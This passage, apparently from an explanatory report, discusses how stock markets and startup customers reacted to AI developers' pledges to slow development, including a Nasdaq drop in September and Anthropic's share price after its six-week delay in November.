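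On 14 September, the first trading day after the leaders of four AI developers endorsed a slower pace of AI development, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell by 147 points, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. That was probably less than 1%. The drop is weak evidence of what investors thought of the promises, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares at the time. Investors who expected less AI development could sell shares in chipmakers, for instance, but those companies had made no promises. The war with Iran was also raising oil prices and unsettling markets.

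The slowdown also worried some startups that buy from Anthropic and OpenAI, Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, and its likely effect on the two companies' share offerings was unclear. A startup that builds its product on another company's model may be counting on a better model next year. If so, a promise that makes a frontier developer more careful could make business harder for small companies that had no say in it.

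The reaction to Anthropic's six-week delay in November is easier to interpret, because by then investors could trade its shares. Anthropic delayed on its own 11 days after trading began, although its filing had described this as a task for the whole industry, and its share price rose. Investors may have thought that the delay would protect a valuable company from a disaster, or that it would cost very little. They could react very differently to a six-month delay if a rival were already selling a better model.
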